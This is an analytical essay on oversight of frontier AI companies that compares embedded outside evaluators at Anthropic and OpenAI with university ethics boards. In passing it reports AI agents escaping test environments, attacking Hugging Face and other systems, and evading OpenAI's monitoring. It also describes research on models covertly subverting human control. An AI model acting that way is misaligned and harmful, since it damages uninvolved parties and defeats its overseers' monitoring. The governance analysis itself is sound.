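Safety units in AI companies most resemble university IRBs in who controls the reviewers, because a company can understaff its safety unit just as a university can understaff its IRB. The experiments on hired experts and accountants should also apply fairly well, since they found bias in people who merely believed they worked for one side. Deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk leaves as much room for interpretation as deciding whether a trial's risks are "reasonable".

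The first big difference is that an IRB's refusal legally binds the university, while an AI company can proceed against its reviewers' advice, change the rules they apply, or go without reviewers altogether, unless it has promised regulators or the public otherwise. OpenAI has asked for firmer rules, calling on Congress in a policy statement to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and backing California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. It would presumably find binding rules easier to accept if its competitors had to follow them too.

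The second difference is the size of the stake. University reviewers face pressure over a few promising inventions, while reviewers at OpenAI or Anthropic face it over every major model. In the approval model, a slightly loyal reviewer accepted risks of up to 7.5 per cent when the institution faced no liability. If the institution's gain were ten times larger, the same reviewer would accept up to 30 per cent. To bring the cut-off back to 5 per cent, the institution's loss for each harm would also have to be ten times larger, at 10,000. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so there may be no penalty large enough for the largest harms.

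Several university safeguards also don't work for AI companies. An AI company can't sell its stake in its own product, and a default ban on testing one's own invention would prevent it from testing its own models. It can't send the work to a neutral hospital either, although it can let outsiders test the model. It can still keep sales staff from influencing reviewers, and it can have a governing body whose members have no financial stake in the company, like Anthropic's trustees.

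Finally, most of the people at risk never agreed to the risk. A trial participant can read a consent form, ask about the university's shares and leave. Hugging Face had no such choice when OpenAI's agents attacked it during an evaluation it was not part of. Safety units exist mainly to prevent harm to outsiders, most of which IRBs leave aside. No one in the review represents those outsiders as a family might represent a patient. Adding an unaffiliated member to the advisory group would be a modest first step.

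AI companies have one advantage over ethics boards. Much of the evidence about a model comes from tests that someone else could repeat, as Gujarat's inspectors repeated the chimney readings. A second team could check whether Astra never took the bait, but it would need the version of the model without production safeguards, which only OpenAI can supply.

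## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Outsiders have tested AI models for years, but mostly just before a release and with whatever the company chose to send them. OpenAI has let independent groups try early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading companies to go further and take in embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day.

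Unlike an IRB, embedded evaluators can't stop the work they review. Those at Anthropic and OpenAI have no vote on whether to train or release a model. Their influence comes from what they see and whom they can tell, so the clauses in their agreements on access and publication matter most.

### Five agreements

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations.

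| Agreement | What the evaluators examine | Main limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, using its internal tools and systems | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions, and OpenAI must confirm what staff say in conversation unless Apollo can establish it independently |
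| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Redactions, and no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will work at OpenAI's offices under these terms:

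- Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.
- OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- The team can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. It can also study selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents. It may ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
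- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of the text, and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.
- Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.
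- The committee receives the complete report, without redactions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep the most important findings from the public. If OpenAI found a model alarming and kept it in-house, Transluce could tell the public nothing about it, even if staff used the model every day. The committee would still know, and it has the power to halt a release. The value of these terms therefore depends on how willing the committee is to act against a company in which its parent foundation holds a large stake.

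### Where the terms differ

METR takes no fee either. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes it as a non-profit that runs on donations but accepts access and tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and charge for model use. Goodfire's position is less clear, because it sells tools for studying the insides of AI models and will use its own platform at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

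Both companies have a say over who the evaluators are. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff individually, and its protocols for all four organisations cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These rules deal with personal and financial conflicts, but a company that approves individual evaluators could also reject one for being difficult. Publishing the reasons for each rejection would discourage this.

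Anthropic gives outside evaluators the widest access. It gave six METR staff company hardware and workspace, and let them use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Its other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI gives each organisation access to specific material for a specific question. It lets METR sample versions of a model saved during the largest run, transcripts of the model's behaviour and the monitoring records, and METR sets its own priorities within that run.

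OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring systems again. In October, METR reported that testers in an earlier test had found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether this happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports.

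Apollo's publication terms let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's testimony unpublished when Apollo has no other proof. For example, if an employee described pressure to hurry a safety test, Apollo might find no document to prove it.

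OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before the public hears about them. Constantin (2026) reported this in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* as one of the principles the company published in September. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a security hole that someone could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions, which nobody could use in an attack.

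Transluce's published terms don't cover who can end the pilot early. This may not matter much, because OpenAI can decline to arrange another. The two intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while negotiating for the next round of access. Anthropic's commitment has no end date, but Anthropic made it unilaterally and could withdraw it the same way.

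### What METR found at Anthropic

The first substantial test of these arrangements came on November 5, 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. This matters for safety because a company that uses its models to help build better ones could move faster than anyone can check the results.

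The work ran from August 12 to October 29, beginning two months before Anthropic announced the new access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, which over eleven weeks comes to roughly half a year of one person's work. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

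Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. Scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but was substantially uncertain.

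METR also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but readers would probably have imagined a speed-up well below 2. METR concluded that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration.

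A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider working only from the public report could not have reached either judgment with much confidence.

### What Anthropic removed

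Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could not block METR's main conclusions, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended them on the same grounds but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He also said he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

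The reason is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as commercial interest. If Anthropic has found a way to double its speed, publishing the method could speed up everyone else, which Amodei had warned against in September. But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost anything, and only Anthropic and METR can judge whether it applies to each redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had other reasons to care about what was published.

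METR's earlier work for Anthropic suggests that redaction depends heavily on how much the evaluators have seen.

| Published in 2026 | What METR reviewed | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | The abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final wording |
| October 20 | The Risk Report's section on misalignment | Could veto or redact it | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
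| November 5 | The speed-up of Anthropic's research | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

METR (2026) described the September work as an unpaid agreement. In October Anthropic had a veto, its strongest formal power, but barely interfered. However, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was fairly lightweight and drew only on the company's internal Risk Report. In November METR had far more access, which gave the company far more to remove. The public therefore doesn't automatically learn more when evaluators get deeper access, even if publishing terms improve.

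Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argued in September for publishing as much evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) said publication would let companies copy each other's safety methods and let outside scientists, who gain much less from fast progress, help set standards. It would also let people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra thought the Hugging Face report had come fairly close to this ideal, though METR had not shared its prompts or code.

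The November assessment fell well short of it, partly because of its subject. Evidence about why research sped up can help other companies speed up too, whereas evidence about how a security incident happened can help them prevent one. A second evaluator could examine the unredacted evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusions. This would be similar to the repeat readings in Gujarat and would not require making the secrets public.

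### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay appeared on September 16, before the October terms and the November assessment.

The evidence for the charge of closeness comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has also worked from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. By that standard, Gyges thought, METR would probably have to step aside from work on Anthropic. Klitzman's interviewees described the same loyalty problem on university boards, but AI evaluation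 has fewer people to choose from.

METR's published record is the best evidence that outside evaluators can stay independent while working inside AI companies. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. The argument centred on a staff survey that was too small and asked overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had been wrong at first. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host would probably not have published the original.

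In both May and November, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low. It may well have been low, and in May METR drew on evidence outside the report, including its own tests. But one would also expect a reviewer who was friendly yet honest to accept the conclusion while criticizing the argument. Moore's experiments found that people paid a flat fee still leaned towards their side, so the absence of a fee doesn't rule out bias. The relationship would be properly tested only if an evaluator thought the risk was high and the company disagreed.

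Gyges's criticism of the staffing was fair at the time. Two and a half people can't follow everything in a company that trains several models at once, and the team is still small after Anthropic's move to six staff. Money is less of an obstacle now, since METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It may be harder to find people who have the right skills and no close friends in the industry.

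Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges is plainly right that the evaluators lack the same authority, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also wrote that the proposal looked suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight. The November assessment is evidence against that, because Anthropic let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's public report had understated the speed-up.

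### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The main complaint at OpenAI was that the access did not match what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had "very narrow scopes". As far as she could tell, only two of the four organisations were really allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

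Under Apollo's rules, its team can talk freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx thought interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots". An employee with a concern is unlikely to raise it if the company must hear about the conversation first, especially a month after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been METR's technical contact.

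OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The dismissed researchers had asked for written rules on working with outsiders, and OpenAI now has some, though they are probably much tighter than those researchers had in mind.

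Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI did it voluntarily and chose good organisations, but thought it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside evaluators. It did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign of retreat. Transluce has said that its access is not comparable to an employee's, which largely confirms the criticism. It also called the pilot a first step, so the 2027 agreement will be better evidence of what OpenAI intends.

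### What recurs from paid outside boards

Outside evaluation of AI companies shares two weaknesses with commercial IRBs. The company chooses its evaluators, as a drug sponsor chooses its IRB, and it does not have to invite a strict one back. It can also spread the work among several organisations and keep the ones it finds easiest. The Gujarat reform dealt with this by assigning auditors at random, which no AI company has proposed.

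Ownership can also compromise a reviewer's independence. A drug company's parent bought a stake in the firm that reviewed the drug company's trials. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but a reviewer that might sell itself to the company it reviews has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A cooling-off period for individual staff would not cover the sale of an organisation.

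Fees are a smaller problem here. METR and Transluce lose no income if a company dislikes their reports, but they do lose access, and an organisation that exists to study the most advanced models can't do much without it. Donors may also care about access, because an evaluator inside the leading companies is easier to fund than one outside. The pressure to please companies is probably weaker than it would be with a direct fee, since an evaluator that leaves in protest can still raise money and publish its reasons.

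Other weaknesses are new. An embedded evaluator has no approval to withhold, so it has less leverage than a commercial IRB when a company declines a request. Redaction is also new, at least in this form, because IRB deliberations are usually confidential and boards rarely face the question of what to cut from a published verdict. Embedded evaluators tell the public more than ethics boards do, but the company decides how much of the evidence they can publish.

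The disclosure clauses are more valuable than they look, because if METR had been able to publish its conclusions but not mention the redactions, readers would have taken the published evidence for the whole case. But the clauses work only if lawmakers, customers or investors treat it as a bad sign when a company declines ten requests and redacts most of the evidence.

### Access that a company can't withdraw

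A legal duty would be the most direct way to stop a company from withdrawing access. Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. As of December 4 it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three is law, and the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to Chan and Huamani.

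Government evaluators would not need a company's invitation, but the government would need enough skilled people to do the work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, published in April, describes the government's existing testing as broken. Government oversight can also be thin, as in medical research, where the office that oversees IRBs for the health department averaged about seven inspections a year. A government might end up hiring from the same small group as METR, which says it already gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. The evaluators would still have social ties to the companies, but the companies could no longer send them away.

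A smaller step would be to write evaluators' access into an agreement that is already binding, such as the one with the attorneys general that gave OpenAI's safety committee its power to halt a release. This would be harder to drop than a promise in an announcement. Nobody appears to have proposed it, and it would bind only one company.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A provider can't cancel these powers, though they don't put anyone permanently inside a company. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed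 that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Those cases may show how far the law reaches. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model once it was on the market but not the internal tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders would still need the company's permission to see those tests.
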